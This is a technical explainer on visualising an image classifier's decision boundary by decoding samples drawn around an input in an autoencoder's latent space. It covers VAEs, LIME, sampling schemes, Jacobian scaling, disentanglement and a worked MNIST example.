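# Visualising a classifier's decision boundary with samples from a generative latent space

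## Decision boundaries, autoencoders and the basic procedure

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Most image classifiers are neural networks, and a network's decision depends on too many numbers for anyone to work out the reason from them. Researchers in explainable AI, the study of how to make such decisions intelligible, often examine which changes to an input would change the answer instead of examining the network's internals. The inputs at which the answer changes make up the classifier's decision boundary. Near a handwritten 4, for example, the boundary may separate shapes the classifier labels 4 from shapes it labels 9.

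Visualising a decision boundary requires examples from both sides of it. One way to get them is to train a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an example into a short list of numbers and expands the list back into an example. Changing the numbers slightly before expanding them produces a new but similar example. The classifier labels each new example, and the boundary lies where the labels change.

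### What the boundary is

Write $f$ for the classifier under study and $f(x)$ for the label it gives to an input $x$. A network for $c$ classes typically computes $c$ scores, $s_1(x), \dots, s_c(x)$, and its label is the class with the highest score. Karimi, Derr and Tang, in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs on which their scores are equal. That set is slightly too large, because two classes can tie for third place while another wins easily. The definition in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) requires a tie for first place:

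$$\{x : s_i(x) = s_j(x) = \max_q s_q(x) \text{ for some } i \neq j\}.$$

If a classifier returns only labels, there are no scores to compare. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a definition that uses labels alone: $x$ lies on the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ such that one of the two inputs gets the label $i$ and the other gets $j$. This definition suits latent sampling, which only queries $f$ for labels. The definitions rarely conflict, because wherever the scores vary continuously, they are tied at any point where the label flips.

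### The datasets, and the trouble with 784 dimensions

Most experiments with the method use two collections of small images, one of which is MNIST. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes its 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Census Bureau employees wrote some of the digits and high-school students wrote the rest. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with grey values from 0 to 255.

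*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a harder replacement for MNIST in the same format. It has 70,000 product images from the online shop Zalando in ten classes: T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. In the paper's benchmark, one support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, got 97.3% of the MNIST test images right but only 89.7% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still lists both collections among widely used benchmarks. They are about the easiest material for an autoencoder, because each image has a single centred object, no colour and an empty background. A good picture of a digit classifier's boundary is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on street scenes.

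Even these images have far too many dimensions for us to look at the boundary directly. A 28 by 28 image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, and the boundary is normally a 783-dimensional surface. Mapping it by brute force, with only ten grey levels per pixel, would take $10^{784}$ queries. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), even the exact distance from one image to the nearest boundary point is intractable for deep networks, so researchers have to approximate it. Intuition from two or three dimensions doesn't help much either. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) points to the concentration of distances, which means that in high dimensions most pairs of points are about equally far apart.

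t-SNE, a standard algorithm that tries to keep similar points together, can flatten the images onto a plane. *High-Dimensional Data Classification in Concentric Coordinates* (2025) shows that t-SNE, applied to the 60,000 MNIST training images, misrepresents the borders between classes and puts stray points inside the wrong clusters. Standard t-SNE also does not map points on the plane back to images, so an empty spot between two clusters does not correspond to any image that $f$ could classify.

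### Why random changes make poor neighbours

Even if we can't visualise the whole decision boundary, we may still be able to visualise the part near one input $x$. The obvious way is to make many altered copies of $x$ and see which ones the classifier labels differently. How well this works depends largely on how we alter $x$.

Random pixel changes are a poor way to explore the decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* notes that the existence of adversarial examples, inputs that a tiny, carefully chosen change moves into another class, indicates that natural images lie close to the boundary. Yet the same networks tend to be robust to random noise. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If the boundary near $x$ is almost flat and lies at distance $d$, a random step in 784 dimensions has a root-mean-square component of only $1/\sqrt{784} = 1/28$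 of its length in the direction that leads straight to the boundary. The step must therefore be about $28d$ long to cross the boundary with any regularity, and a step that long covers the digit in noise. So the labels either stay the same or change on images that no one would write.

Masking whole regions is a more careful approach. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which became one of the best-known explanation methods. For an image, LIME works as follows. A standard algorithm cuts $x$ into patches of similar adjoining pixels, called super-pixels. Each neighbour keeps a random selection of the patches and has grey in place of the others, so a list $z'$ of ones and zeros describes it completely. The classifier returns its probability for the class in question on each neighbour $z$, and LIME fits a simple linear model $h$ to the answers by minimising

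$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - h(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-\mathrm{dist}(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $f(z)$ stands for that probability and the weight $\pi_x$ makes neighbours close to $x$ count for more. A cap on the number of patches with non-zero weight keeps the result readable. The user sees the patches that spoke most strongly for the class.

LIME uses the neighbours only to compute an explanation, so users don't have to look at them. Each neighbour is the original image with parts masked out. Masking can hide a stroke of a 4, but it can't bend the stroke or close the gap at the top, which are the changes that turn a 4 into a 9. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no pattern of present and absent patches can explain the label. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning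 Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, object that such methods ignore the relationships between pixels and therefore produce neighbourhoods without "meaningful" images. They were promoting a rival method, but the objection is fair, because LIME relies on the classifier's outputs for half-grey images, which it wasn't trained to classify.

We instead want a neighbour that differs from $x$ in the way real examples differ from one another. Realistic digits fill a tiny part of the 784-dimensional space, called the data manifold, and almost every other point is noise. The word "manifold" suggests a thin curved sheet on which one can move from one digit to another through plausible shapes. In practice, the manifold also depends on the choices of the people who collected the data. Xiao and colleagues left white garments out of Fashion-MNIST because they contrasted too little with the background,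 so a model trained on that dataset has no examples of them.

### Networks that learn the manifold

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $E$, which turns an input into a code of $k$ numbers, and a decoder $D$, which turns a code back into an input. The space of codes is called the latent space, and $k$ is far smaller than the number of pixels. Training adjusts both networks so that the reconstruction $D(E(x))$ is close to $x$. Because the code is too short to hold 784 independent pixel values, the autoencoder has to rely on regularities that real examples share.

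Good reconstruction alone doesn't make the latent space safe to sample from. A plain autoencoder may scatter its codes anywhere, and nothing in its training controls what the decoder produces between them. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, addresses this by having the encoder return a small cloud of codes for each input. The cloud is a normal distribution $q(z|x)$ with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in each latent dimension. (When a method needs a single code $E(x)$, the usual choice is the mean.) Training minimises

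$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The left-hand part is the reconstruction term, which measures how improbable the original $x$ is under the decoder's output $p(x|z)$ for a code drawn at random from the cloud. Since the code can come from anywhere in the cloud, the decoder has to return something like $x$ throughout it, so nearby codes tend to decode to similar examples.

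The other part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when they are identical. It compares the cloud for $x$ with a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, the prior, normally a standard normal distribution around the origin. For that choice Kingma and Welling derive an exact expression:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\bigr).$$

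With one latent dimension, the penalty is 0 for a cloud with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving the mean to 3 raises it to 4.5, and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 instead raises it to about 1.8. The term thus penalises clouds that drift away or contract to isolated dots. Without it, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the model could give every input its own narrow, distant cloud, leaving a "fractured" latent space. The penalty conflicts with the other term, so a tidier space loses some detail, because the decoder can only output a compromise where the clouds of different inputs overlap. The negative of the sum of the two terms is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to $x$. Kingma and Welling's later *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this the evidence lower bound.

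*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) gives an example with MNIST digits and a VAE that has only two latent dimensions. Digits of the same class cluster together on the latent plane, but the 4s and 9s partly overlap, and a new point sampled from the overlap may decode to a digit that looks like both. Such digits are useful for locating the border between 4 and 9.

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two competing networks. The generator maps random numbers to examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example came from the training data. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated examples from training examples, while the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator can't distinguish. The original GAN has no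 encoder, so explaining a particular image first requires finding a generator input, or code, that produces a similar image, either by a search or with an extra network.

The adversarial autoencoder combines the two ideas. In *Adversarial Autoencoders*, Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) kept the encoder and decoder but replaced the KL term with a discriminator applied to the codes. Each round of training begins with a reconstruction phase, which improves $D(E(x))$. A regularisation phase then trains the discriminator to distinguish codes from draws of the prior, and afterwards adjusts the encoder to fool it. On MNIST with two latent dimensions, their VAE left gaps in the plane where no digits mapped, while the adversarial autoencoder filled the plane.

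It is hard to say how much such holes matter. The comparison rests on plots of one small model of each kind, made by the inventors of one of them. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) found that a two-dimensional VAE for Fashion-MNIST still returned recognisable images at latent points well outside the region where the training codes lay. A VAE's decoder evidently maps stray codes to images like those it learned to produce. This helps if the aim is natural-looking neighbours, but it also means that a neighbour can look natural even if its code came from a poorly mapped region.

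### The procedure

Given a trained autoencoder, a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, the method has four steps:

1. Encode the input: $z_0 = E(x)$.
2. Choose latent points $z_1, \dots, z_m$ around $z_0$, at random or on a regular grid.
3. Decode each point into a generated neighbour, $x_i = D(z_i)$.
4. Ask the classifier for its label, $y_i = f(x_i)$.

The result is a neighbourhood of new examples, each labelled by the classifier. *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows these examples directly to a person, whereas ABELE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, fits a decision tree to them. Other methods follow a single path through latent space from an input across the classifier's boundary. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) credits two groups, both writing in 2018, with techniques of this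 kind, and *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) shows images changing along such a path until the classifier switches class.

All of these variants look at $f$ through the decoder. The classifier never receives a latent point, only what the decoder makes of it, so the function whose boundary appears in the picture is

$$g(z) = f(D(z)).$$

This is $f$ restricted to the inputs that the decoder can produce. If $D$ is continuous, every boundary point $z$ of $g$ decodes to a boundary point $D(z)$ of $f$, because arbitrarily close to $z$ there is a $z'$ with a different label, $D(z')$ is then arbitrarily close to $D(z)$, and $f$ gives those two inputs different labels. So the picture shows the classifier's own boundary, whereas LIME approximates the classifier with a linear model. But with ten latent dimensions, the decoder's outputs form a set of at most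 ten dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, and the picture omits any part of $f$'s boundary outside that set. The picture is centred on $D(E(x))$ rather than the original input $x$, which may also lie outside the set.

An example with three pixels shows the consequence. Let $f$ output "A" when $x_1 + 5x_3 > 1$ and "B" otherwise, and suppose the third pixel was black (value 0) in every training image. A perfect decoder is then $D(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, z_2, 0)$, and $g$ outputs "A" when $z_1 > 1$. The plotted boundary is a straight line that depends only on the first pixel, although $f$ gives the third pixel five times as much weight. Now suppose instead that the third pixel was always a fifth as bright as the second in the training images. The decoder becomes $D(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, z_2, z_2/5)$, and the boundary tilts to $z_1 + z_2 = 1$. A viewer would naturally conclude that the second pixel affects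 the classification, although $f$ does not use it.

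## Choosing which latent points to sample

The procedure does not specify how to choose the latent points around $z_0 = E(x)$ in its second step. Zeng and colleagues set three conditions for a good neighbourhood: its examples should be close to $x$ in meaning, at least part of the boundary should be visible, and a person should be able to look through all the examples. These conditions conflict because points very close to $z_0$ decode to near-copies of $x$ that usually all get the same label, while points far enough away to reach the boundary may decode to images that have little to do with $x$.

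### Steps along single axes

The simplest scheme changes one latent dimension at a time. Zeng and colleagues gave their VAE 10 latent dimensions for MNIST and 20 for Fashion-MNIST, and moved along each axis with a default step length of 1. Sampling five positions on each of ten axes requires about 50 decodings. A full grid of the same positions requires $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$, and viewing them at one image per second would take 113 days.

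Full grids are practical only in two or three dimensions. *Quasi Monte Carlo Methods Enable Extremely Low-Dimensional Deep Generative Models* (Martinez and Williams, 2026) used 6,724 evenly spread points to examine two-dimensional latent spaces. The same density in ten dimensions would take $6{,}724^5$ points, or about $10^{19}$.

Stepping along each latent axis takes few samples because it skips every diagonal direction. Suppose the boundary near $z_0$ is flat and lies at latent distance $m$, and let the unit vector $n$ point from $z_0$ to the nearest point on it. Along axis $j$, the boundary is $m/|n_j|$ away. If the components of $n$ have equal magnitude on all ten axes, each $|n_j|$ is $1/\sqrt{10}$ and this distance is about $3.2m$. With $m = 1$ and steps that reach 2 units in each direction, all 50 images get the same label. A viewer would think the label was stable around $x$, although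 a diagonal step of length 1 changes it.

Larger generators have too many latent axes to step along each one. StyleGAN2, a GAN for realistic photographs, has 512 latent dimensions, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, consider one slider per dimension impractical. They group nearby codes into overlapping balls, run a principal component analysis inside each to find the directions in which those codes vary most, and step along these directions instead of the axes. On photographs of wild animals, six local components reproduced the codes with less error than eight components computed from the whole collection. The local directions are therefore good for exploring the generator, but not necessarily for finding the boundary, because the analysis doesn't use $f$.

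### Gaussian clouds

Random sampling covers the diagonals too. The usual choice is $z_i = z_0 + s\,\varepsilon_i$, where each $\varepsilon_i$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution in $k$ dimensions and $s$ is the width of the cloud. With the same flat boundary at distance $m$, only the component of the step along $n$ determines whether a point crosses. That component, $s\,n\cdot\varepsilon_i$, is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, whatever the number of dimensions. The share of points that cross is therefore

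$$P(s\,n\cdot\varepsilon > m) = \Phi(-m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a boundary at $m = 2$ and ten latent dimensions, this gives:

| Width $s$ | Share across the boundary | Expected number out of 200 | Typical distance from $z_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.006 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 32 | 6.3 |
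| 4 | 30.9% | 62 | 12.6 |

Five points are enough to show that a boundary exists, but not what shape it has. Doubling the width to $s = 2$ yields six times as many points, but it also makes the steps longer, as the last column shows. A step has $k$ components whose squares average $s^2$, so its typical length is $s\sqrt{k}$, or about 6.3 in ten dimensions. If the training codes follow the prior, two unrelated training examples are typically $\sqrt{2k}$ apart, or about 4.5. The typical "neighbour" of a digit is therefore further from it than a digit picked at random from the training set.

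Narrowing the cloud to compensate fails when there are many dimensions. Holding the typical distance at 4 requires $s = 4/\sqrt{k}$. With ten dimensions, 5.7% of the points still cross a boundary at $m = 2$, but with 128 dimensions only about eight in a billion do. Random pixel changes are useless for the same reason, and a latent space avoids the problem only if it has few dimensions.

There is also evidence that wide clouds decode badly. *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) describes an MNIST model with 128 latent dimensions. Random draws from its prior decoded to meaningless images, although a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the digit from the codes of real images with 95% accuracy. The codes were well organised, but the random draws landed away from them. Using fewer dimensions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Latent Space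 Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) fitted two ordinary Gaussians to the codes of 0s and 1s and drew 40 points from each. Several points fell where the decoder had not been trained, and they decoded to blurry images. Some methods therefore truncate the cloud, and ABELE generates its points with a genetic algorithm and uses a discriminator to reject implausible ones.

### Shells of growing radius

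A Gaussian cloud needs a width before anyone knows how far away the boundary is. C-CHVAE, a method by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, avoids this by starting at $z_0$ and searching outwards. They wanted counterfactual explanations, small changes to an input that would change the decision, for people whom a model had refused credit. The search uses shells

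$$S(z_0, r_1, r_2) = \{z : r_1 \le \lVert z - z_0\rVert \le r_2\}$$

and runs as follows:

1. Start with $r = 0$ and a fixed thickness $\Delta r$.
2. Draw a batch of points from the shell between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, choosing a random direction and then a random radius for each.
3. Decode the points and query the classifier.
4. If any label differs from that of $x$, return the differing point closest to $z_0$.
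5. Otherwise increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and repeat, giving up when the search leaves the range of the training codes.

(The printed algorithm gives the limits of the shell as $r$ and $\Delta r$, evidently a slip, since the shell would be empty once $r$ exceeded $\Delta r$.)

The search needs only labels from $f$. The encoder and decoder also take fixed attributes such as age into account, so no suggestion requires a person to become younger. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the method on artificial data from three clusters in a plane, with a classifier that accepts everything above a horizontal line. For one of the clusters, a competing method that searches spheres in the input space produced suggestions straight above the original points, in a corner that contained no data. Most of C-CHVAE's suggestions lay within the clusters. On real credit records its suggestions were also less often outliers,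 by up to 20 percentage points, but they required larger changes. With such records, the decoder's output for a category such as occupation has to be rounded to an actual category. *TABCF* (2024) found that this rounding biases which types of feature the suggestions change.

The growing shell looks as if it measures the distance to the boundary, but in more than a few dimensions it overshoots. For a flat boundary at distance $m$, the share of a sphere of radius $r > m$ that lies beyond it is

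$$\frac{\int_0^{\arccos(m/r)} \sin^{k-2}\theta \, d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{k-2}\theta \, d\theta}.$$

With $m = 2$ and ten dimensions, this fraction is about 1 in 19,000 at radius 2.2, 1 in 80 at radius 3 and 1 in 17 at radius 4. A search with 200 points per shell and $\Delta r = 0.5$ would probably find its first crossing in the sixth shell, after about 1,200 decodings, and give a distance between 2.5 and 3. Searching back along the line to $z_0$ would remove part of the error, but not the part caused by approaching the boundary at an angle.

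Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the points as uniformly distributed over each shell, but drawing the radius uniformly favours the inside. The innermost shell is a full ball, and half its points land within half its radius, a region that holds only about a thousandth of the volume in ten dimensions. This bias helps a search for the nearest crossing. The stopping rule is harder to defend because it compares each latent coordinate with the smallest and largest values among the training codes, which define a box around them. If the codes filled a ball that just touched the sides of a ten-dimensional box, the ball would take up 0.25% of the box, and the rule would not stop the search from sampling the rest.

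The main drawback of C-CHVAE for visualisation is that it stops at the first change of label, so it shows only one place where the label changes and may reveal only one of several neighbouring classes. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the distance to the boundary with growing shells, then sample a cloud of suitable width.

### Equal steps, unequal changes

All these schemes measure distance in latent units, but a step of length 1 may alter an image drastically in one direction and hardly at all in another. For a small step $\delta$, calculus gives $D(z+\delta) \approx D(z) + J\delta$. Here $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row per pixel and one column per latent dimension, which records how fast each pixel changes along each axis. The squared change in the image is therefore

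$$\lVert D(z+\delta) - D(z)\rVert^2 \approx \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta.$$

Take a latent space with two dimensions, a decoder that is linear near $z_0$, and

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A unit step changes the image by $\sqrt{25} = 5$ along the horizontal axis and by $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ along the vertical axis. Suppose that one stretch of the boundary crosses the horizontal axis at distance 1 and another crosses the vertical axis at distance 2. The horizontal crossing is nearer in latent space, but reaching it changes the image by 5, compared with 1 for the vertical crossing. A Gaussian cloud with $s = 1$ has 16% of its points beyond the horizontal crossing and 2.3% beyond the vertical one, so most of the samples that cross the boundary do so in the direction that requires the larger change to the image.

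The remedy is to draw the steps from a normal distribution with covariance $s^2(J^\top J)^{-1}$. In the example, the standard deviation becomes $s/5$ horizontally and $2s$ vertically, and the image changes by similar amounts in both directions. Estimating $J$ takes little compute when $k$ is small. It involves decoding $z_0$ and one slightly shifted point per axis, then taking differences, so ten dimensions need eleven decodings. The correction works badly when the decoder ignores a latent dimension, because the formula then produces enormous steps along it.

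In digit models the change is especially fast near the borders between classes. Martinez and Williams mapped the size of the Jacobian across a two-dimensional latent space for MNIST and found its peaks in the gaps between clusters of digits. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, explains such peaks with a solvable model. Two equally common classes each consist of a single image, $a$ or $-a$, and the encoder gives them clouds with means $\pm c$ and standard deviation $w$ on a latent line. The decoder that minimises squared error returns the average of the two images, weighted by how probable each is at $z$. For normal clouds this works out as

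$$D(z) = a\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{c\,z}{w^2}\right).$$

At the optimum, $c^2 + w^2 = 1$. With $w = 0.3$, the class means lie 1.9 apart, and 96% of the change from one image to the other happens in the middle fifth of that distance. Along the rest of the line between the means, the image barely changes. A unit step can skip the whole transition, so the viewer sees a clear 4 and then a clear 9, without the ambiguous shapes in between. Zeng and colleagues recommend a fairly large step so that the two sides of the boundary look clearly different, and let the user shorten it afterwards. When the transition is this narrow, the user needs the shorter steps to see where the label changes.

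Some latent spaces are more even. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) examined VAEs for photographs of faces and of house numbers and found little curvature, with straight latent lines close to the shortest routes through the generated images. Because curvature varies between models, the only safe approach is to check the decoder being used.

Arvanitidis and colleagues used $J^\top J$ to measure the length of a whole path between two codes by adding up the small image changes along it. They defined the distance between the codes as the length of the shortest path, and tested this distance by clustering MNIST codes in three sets of three digits. Compared with straight-line distance, it raised the F-measure, which scores agreement with the true digits out of 100%, from 78% to 94% on the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% on the digits 5, 6 and 9.

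Their distance also has a term for the decoder's uncertainty, which makes paths through empty regions long:

$$M = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma,$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the decoder's mean output and of its standard deviation. A standard VAE's uncertainty is unreliable away from the training data, so they replaced that part of the decoder with a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training codes. Random walks that used $M$ stayed among the training codes, while ordinary ones drifted away. Such walks are another way to sample around $z_0$, at a higher computing cost.

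Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, used the same $M$ to search for a changed label. Their method steps along $-M^{-1}\nabla\ell$, where $\ell$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the desired answer. Multiplying by $M^{-1}$ discourages movement where the image changes fast or the decoder is unsure. They tested it on census records, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and measured realism by the average distance to the nearest training record. After 100 steps, ordinary gradient descent had changed 99% of the labels, with a distance of 0.33. With $M$ the figures were 96% and 0.06. The method is slower, though. After 50 steps it had changed only 70% of the labels, while ordinary gradient descent had changed 99%. On a set of credit records, $M$ reduced the distance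 only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.021, and the share of changed labels fell from 100% to 92%.

The search by Pegios and colleagues needs derivatives of $f$, which a classifier that returns only labels doesn't provide. The matrix $M$ depends only on the decoder, so it can still be used for sampling. It requires a smooth decoder and, as *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) points out, a meaningful distance between outputs. Pixel distance is a doubtful choice because shifting a digit sideways by two pixels changes many pixel values but nothing a reader cares about. Pegios and colleagues also tried measuring change in the classifier's own last layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, object that an ordinary classifier's features share its weakness to adversarial examples, so a path can be short by that measure and still end in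 an image that merely fools the classifier. They use features from networks trained to resist such attacks, and report better counterfactuals on three image datasets. For 28 by 28 digits, pixel distance is probably good enough to show which latent directions change the image far too quickly or too slowly.

### Axes that change several features at once

Even when the steps are the right size, the viewer still has to identify what changed. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by entanglement, meaning that moving through a standard VAE's latent space usually alters several features together. Let $u$ be the slant of a handwritten 4 and $v$ the width of the gap at its top, and suppose the latent axes are $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. A unit step along $z_1$ then changes both features by 0.71. If the classifier relies only on the gap, the label changes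 along both axes, but so does the slant, and the viewer may well attribute the label change to the slant.

The standard normal prior doesn't prevent this, because it is the same in every direction and so favours no set of axes. Other parts of the training can align groups of codes with the axes, but Kalinin warns that such alignment doesn't by itself mean the axes separate the underlying features. In a very small latent space, some mixing is unavoidable. Martinez and Williams fitted a two-dimensional model to artificial images that vary in six features. The three colours varied smoothly across the plane, but shape, size and orientation were arranged much less regularly.

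The best-known remedy is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the VAE's training objective by a number $\beta$, so that $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) found that separating the features well generally took a $\beta$ above 1. To see why this costs detail, average the KL term over the training data, writing $q(z)$ for the distribution of all the codes together:

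$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The divergence on the right pushes the codes as a whole towards the prior, whose dimensions are independent, which encourages separate features. The term $I(x;z)$ is the amount of information the code carries about the input. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains that a larger $\beta$ penalises both terms, so the axes separate features better but the reconstructions get worse.

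This is a serious problem for pictures of a decision boundary, because a feature that the code drops can't appear in any generated neighbour. If $f$ relies on the gap at the top of a 4 and the β-VAE blurs it away, the neatly separated axes show only features that don't matter to $f$. In Kalinin's two-image model, which is the extreme case, raising $\beta$ first widens the transition between the classes, which should make borderline shapes easier to sample. Once $\beta$ exceeds $\lVert a\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the decoder's noise, both images get the same code and the transition disappears. A VAE trained on small 0s and 1s only partly matched this prediction. Stronger regularisation brought the classes together, but the transition, measured from the mean codes, narrowed instead of widening.

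Later work tries to reduce the trade-off. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) proposes letting the code carry more information as training proceeds. *DynamicVAE* (2020) adjusts $\beta$ automatically during training, brings it down to 1 or less, and reports good separation with much better reconstructions. Reconstruction quality, the usual criterion for choosing among such models, is a poor guide to how well a model separates the features, as the 2016 paper noted.

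A latent axis is easier to describe when it controls a single feature, but it doesn't necessarily point towards the decision boundary. If $f$ labels a digit 9 when the gap is narrow and the stem is straight enough, its boundary runs diagonally between the gap and stem axes, even if they separate the two features perfectly. Steps along either axis alone may miss the boundary.

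## Labelling the samples and drawing them

After choosing the latent points, we decode them, label the results and arrange them so that a person can read them. Decoding and labelling are mechanical, but arranging the samples is harder because the latent space often has ten or more dimensions and a screen has two, so every display leaves out most of the neighbourhood.

After generating and labelling the neighbours as already described, Zeng and colleagues display the images, colouring each by its label. They call the result a classified neighbourhood. For example, around a 4 that their classifier misclassified as a 9, images labelled 4 are purple, images labelled 9 are orange, and images labelled as any other digit are grey. The boundary runs between the purple and orange images.

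In the third stage a user, typically an engineer trying to understand an error, explores the neighbourhood in three ways:

- **Paths.** The user picks latent axes along which the image changes in an interesting way, and lengthens or shortens the steps.
- **Matrices.** The user picks two axes, $i$ and $j$, and gets a table of images. The image in row $r$ and column $c$ is $D(z_0 + r s\,e_i + c s\,e_j)$, where $s$ is the step length and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are unit steps along the two axes. A short step zooms in and a long one zooms out.
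- **Morphs.** The program finds real examples on either side of the boundary and shows a gradual transition between them that passes through $x$.

Looking at the paths before the matrices makes sense because the paths show which axes change the label, and the user can then combine two of those axes in a matrix. Ten axes form 45 pairs, so drawing a 7 by 7 matrix for every pair would produce 2,205 images, more than most users would want to inspect.

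### Morphing through real examples

Paths and matrices follow the latent axes, which may not lead to the boundary. A morph takes its direction from real examples instead. Suppose $x$ is a 4 that the classifier labels 9. The method searches the training set for the real 4, $a$, and the real 9, $b$, whose codes are closest to that of $x$, and builds a path from $a$ through $x$ to $b$.

The pseudocode that Zeng and colleagues printed doesn't do this. It passes latent codes to the classifier without decoding them, and it adds the same increment on every pass through the loop, so the path never advances. It also finds $a$ and then makes no use of it. A version that matches their description is:

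1. Encode the input: $z_0 = E(x)$.
2. Among the training examples of $x$'s true class, find the $a$ that minimises $\lVert E(a) - z_0\rVert_1$. Among those of the class that $f$ wrongly gave, find the $b$ that minimises $\lVert E(b) - z_0\rVert_1$.
3. For $t = 0, 1, \dots, N$, compute $E(a) + \frac{t}{N}\bigl(z_0 - E(a)\bigr)$.
4. For $t = 1, \dots, N$, compute $z_0 + \frac{t}{N}\bigl(E(b) - z_0\bigr)$.
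5. Decode all $2N+1$ codes, query $f$ for the label of each image, and display the images in order, coloured by label.

(If $x$ is itself a training example, the search for $a$ has to skip it.)

Leaving out $a$ is the most damaging of the three mistakes. The classifier labels $x$ as a 9 and probably labels $b$, the real 9, correctly too, so the label often won't change between $x$ and $b$. It changes between $a$ and $x$ instead. If $f$ labels the reconstruction of $a$ as a 4 and that of $x$ as a 9, the label has to switch somewhere between them. None of the sampling schemes in the previous section guarantees a crossing in this way. It would therefore be sensible to require $f$ to label the reconstruction of $a$ correctly, which the published method doesn't do.

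The distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences along the axes. A code one Euclidean unit from $z_0$ is at distance 1 if it lies along a single axis, but at distance $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, if it lies along the diagonal of ten axes. The search therefore favours examples that differ from $x$ in only a few latent coordinates. This may make the morph easier to describe, but the chosen example isn't always the nearest in Euclidean distance.

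### A misread 4 and a misread sandal

Zeng and colleagues tried the method on an MNIST classifier with 94.1% test accuracy and a Fashion-MNIST classifier with 92.5%. The MNIST classifier gets about 590 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, more than twice as many as the support vector machine in Xiao and colleagues' benchmark. This left many errors to explain, some of which a stronger classifier probably wouldn't make.

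For the 4 that the classifier misread as a 9, they picked out three paths along which the digit changed from one into the other. They saw changes in the loop's sharpness and size and in the straightness of a line. From matrices that combined two of these paths, they concluded that an open top helps the classifier recognise a 4 and that rounded strokes can cause it to misclassify the digit as a 9. The morphs of two other misread digits suggested that the loop at the upper left mattered.

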